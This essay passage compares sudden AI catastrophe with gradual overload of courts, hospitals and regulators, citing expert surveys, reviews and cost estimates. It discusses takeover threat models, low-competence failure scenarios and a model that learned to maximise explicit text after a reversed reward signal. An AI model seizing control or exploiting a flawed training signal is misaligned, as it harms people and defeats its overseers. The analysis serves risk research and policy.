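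The frameworks also cover only part of what these companies do. Anthropic says its usage policy and research on societal impacts deal with other concerns. Overload of public institutions doesn't trigger any required action under the frameworks, but people at the companies may still be studying it.

### What experts worry about

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 75 researchers in AI safety and governance, publishing the results in 2021. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. The scenarios included a takeover by a single superintelligent system, Christiano's gradual failure and his more abrupt one, war, and deliberate misuse. The average estimates were fairly similar across scenarios, though individual researchers disagreed widely and most had little confidence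 in their answers. Specialists were therefore already taking slow failure seriously in 2020, but the survey had no scenario about overloaded institutions.

A newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave 272 experts a list of 24 risks and asked which three worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of the experts, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). The loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities each got 21.6 percent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent, so even the leading concern got only about twice that share.

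The survey didn't ask whether experts expected sudden or gradual harm. Centralisation of power and the loss of a shared reality would probably develop slowly, so concern about slow harms in general is fairly common. But a harm's rank among experts' concerns isn't a reliable guide to its danger. Overreliance on AI, another slow harm, ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity, which only people with relevant expertise rated. The researchers suggest that experts may give extra weight to risks outside their own field when those risks come easily to mind.

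Surveys about the speed of AI progress are a poor guide to which path to catastrophe experts expect, because gradual progress can end in a sudden attack and rapid progress can also overload institutions. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from the early 2010s in which the median expert saw a 10 percent chance that AI would go from human level to far beyond it within two years, and a 75 percent chance within thirty. These answers are also old.

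Debates about AI risk often blur the distinction between sudden takeover and slow damage. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues 143 lines of argument about existential risk from AI. Some speakers argue that a catastrophe isn't credible because AI develops gradually and engineers will add safety controls along the way. That argument responds to predictions of a sudden takeover, but not to fears of slow damage, which already assume gradual development.

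### What reviews of the literature cover

Grey and Segerie describe accumulative risks as "less discussed" than decisive ones, though they don't support this with a count of publications. Their review gives accumulative risks about a dozen pages, compared with about 34 for misuse and misalignment. Those dozen pages cover the erosion of knowledge, concentration of power, mass unemployment, values that become impossible to change, and the loss of human skills. Overload appears mainly in the discussion of knowledge, which describes AI producing text faster than fact-checkers and peer reviewers can verify it. The review has no separate section on courts or benefit offices.

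Grey and Segerie also cite an MIT catalogue of more than 1,600 documented AI risks. It classifies them by whether a person or an AI causes the harm, whether anyone intended it, and whether it arises before or after a system's release. It doesn't classify them by how quickly the harm builds up, so it can't be used to measure how much attention gradual risks receive.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The systemic risks it covers are effects on jobs and human autonomy. The report has no separate category for overload, but it gives institutions' capacity to respond to new threats as one example of what makes a society more resilient.

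Interest in slow catastrophe is growing. Jedlička describes accounts of gradual disempowerment as a new class of scenarios and cites four recent works. These works are mostly about people losing influence to AI, so the growing interest may not extend to overload.

### Neglect and underweighting

Overload gets little attention in AI threat models, but that alone doesn't show that it gets too little. A topic is neglected if few people work on it, and underweighted if it gets less work than it deserves. The benefit of extra work on a path to catastrophe is roughly

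benefit = P × L × r

P is the probability of a catastrophe by that path. L is the severity of the catastrophe, which is far greater if nobody can reverse it. r is the share of the risk that the extra work would remove, which is usually larger when few people are working on the problem.

Suppose a catastrophe from overload is a tenth as likely as an equally bad one from sudden failure, but preventing it gets one-fiftieth as much money. If doubling the budget for either problem removes the same share of its risk, an extra pound does five times as much good when spent on overload. If the overload catastrophe is only a hundredth as likely, an extra pound does half as much good when spent on overload. Overload is neglected in both cases but underweighted only in the first. The real probabilities are unknown, so deciding which case applies depends on arguments about how each kind of failure would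 unfold.

Sudden failure may also get too little attention. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI takeover is "much more neglected than it should be" despite growing interest. If so, moving researchers from takeover to overload could make things worse even if overload gets too little weight, and recruiting people from outside the field would be better.

### Reasons to concentrate on sudden failure

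A dangerous ability can appear abruptly even if AI improves steadily. Suppose an attack requires 20 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will complete the attack about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 82 percent of the time. A company that waited for the first successful attacks would have little time to react, so it makes sense to set thresholds in advance and test for them. Real attackers can sometimes correct a mistake, which would make the rise less steep.

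*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the possibility that AI advances quickly inside laboratories while the rest of the economy changes little. The public would then see few warning signs until a company released its new systems. By contrast, a court's growing caseload appears in its annual statistics.

It is also unclear how overload alone could kill most of humanity. A pathogen can spread from person to person, and an AI that seized control could prevent people from recovering. Hospital overload has probably killed thousands of people, but the hospitals kept working. Grey and Segerie note that some researchers consider an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation possible but extremely unlikely. Overload would probably have to combine with something else, such as a pandemic, a war or a hostile AI, to cause extinction.

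Institutions also usually have more time to correct a slow failure. A government that underestimates a backlog this year can hire more people next year. Other institutions already deal with overload in their own services. Auditors report on backlogs and legislatures set staffing budgets, whereas few organisations can test whether a new AI model could help design a weapon. This supports specialisation, but a specialist in courts may not notice that hospitals, courts and security teams are all becoming overloaded for the same reason.

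### Reasons to give overload more weight

The slowness of overload is less reassuring than it first appears, because the people who would need time to act on warnings are the ones falling behind. Even a long period of warning can fail to prevent a disaster, as when inspectors warned about the Fern Hollow Bridge for more than a decade before it collapsed.

This applies to AI regulators too. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter published a statement asking for the AI Office, which oversees the code, to grow to 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act as a whole. They said its excellent employees "constantly have to meet urgent deadlines", so nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. An office in that position might receive clear evidence of a sudden danger and not get to it in time.

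For the same reason, spare capacity can help against sudden failures. A security team that is up to date can install an urgent patch quickly, and a hospital with empty beds can treat more victims of an attack. This is a practical implication of the argument by Bales and others that overload can help a decisive event succeed. But the benefit is limited, since a court with no backlog can do little to stop an AI that steals its developer's model or designs a pathogen.

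### Low-competence failures

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that stories of AI takeover usually overestimate the defenders' competence. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) The stories assume a fairly competent society, so they need an extraordinarily capable AI to defeat it. The essay argues that an AI only slightly better than people could be enough against incompetent defenders, since "ordinary chess is sufficient against an opponent who keeps forgetting the rules".

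Its scenarios include a government that orders a company to switch off its safety measures, officials who play down early deaths, and people who openly help a dangerous AI because they find it exciting or profitable. To support them, it lists embarrassing mistakes at AI companies. At OpenAI, for example, a bug reversed the signal meant to discourage sexually explicit text, and the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The staff were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

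The list shows that skilled organisations make basic errors, but not how often they make them or how many they catch. Overload explains only some of these failures. Hiring more people might let a company watch its training runs overnight, but it wouldn't stop a minister from giving a reckless order. The essay supports giving overload more weight mainly where tired or busy people miss something they would normally have caught.

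Readers replied that a less capable AI would also be less likely to kill everyone. One imagined scams, faulty code and worthless research papers filling the internet until AI development came to a halt. Overload would then do enormous damage but also slow the technology that caused it. Another reader hoped that a severe near miss would make organisations more careful, which is the usual argument that institutions learn from visible harm.

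One commenter thought that different expectations about competence might explain much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about AI risk. A pessimist may agree with an optimist that a safety method could work, but doubt that a rushed company will use it properly. Measuring how often busy safety teams skip checks or miss problems could help settle part of this dispute.

### The argument for resilience

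The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They also doubt that governments can keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands for long. Trying to do so may concentrate AI in a few companies, where one failure could affect everyone.

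Narayanan and Kapoor favour preparing society to absorb many kinds of harm. A company can't always tell whether a marketing email its model writes is honest or part of a scam, for instance, but the recipient's email provider can look for suspicious links and senders. They therefore want stronger defences where attacks arrive, along with better incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. Many of these measures would be useful even if their forecast about AI turned out to be wrong.

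The essay's forecast is the weaker part of its argument. AI capabilities have advanced very quickly since it was written, and claimants and bug hunters adopted chatbots within a few years. Yet institutions have often been slower to adopt AI than the people who send them work, which is consistent with the forecast. This lag makes resilience more urgent but harder to build in time.

General resilience can't replace specific precautions. Extra staff at a benefit office won't protect anyone from an engineered virus, which calls for vaccines, protective equipment and early detection. If AI could soon help a small group create such a virus, it would be reckless to stop testing models for that ability on the grounds that society should be resilient in general.

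### What each emphasis would pay for

Someone who mainly fears sudden failure would fund tests of dangerous capabilities, protection against model theft, and research on making AI systems follow their developers' intentions. Someone who mainly fears overload would pay for judges, claims staff and software maintainers, and for tools that help them check submissions. Both would want faster repair of critical software, better preparation for pandemics, and enough regulators to read the reports AI companies send them.

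Some of the shared measures are cheap by government standards. If each employee cost €150,000 a year, the 200 people that the drafters of the EU code wanted would cost €30 million a year. Hiring a full-time maintainer at $150,000 a year for each of the 680 open-source projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws would cost about $100 million a year, although finding that many qualified people could take years.

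Spare capacity in every public service is much more expensive. A court running at 95 percent of capacity would need 19 percent more capacity to run at 80 percent. In the simplest queueing model, this would cut the average time to finish a case by almost four-fifths. But the court would have to pay the extra people every year, even in years without a surge, and a finance ministry might reasonably prefer staff who could move between courts.

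Courts and hospitals get most of their money from public budgets, while much of the money for AI safety research comes from companies and charities, so giving overload more weight need not take much from research on sudden failure. AI companies could start by estimating how many legal complaints, benefit claims and vulnerability reports their products help people write, and publishing monthly totals that don't identify anyone. German social courts don't count AI-written filings, but they could use a sharp rise in these totals as early warning that more filings are coming.
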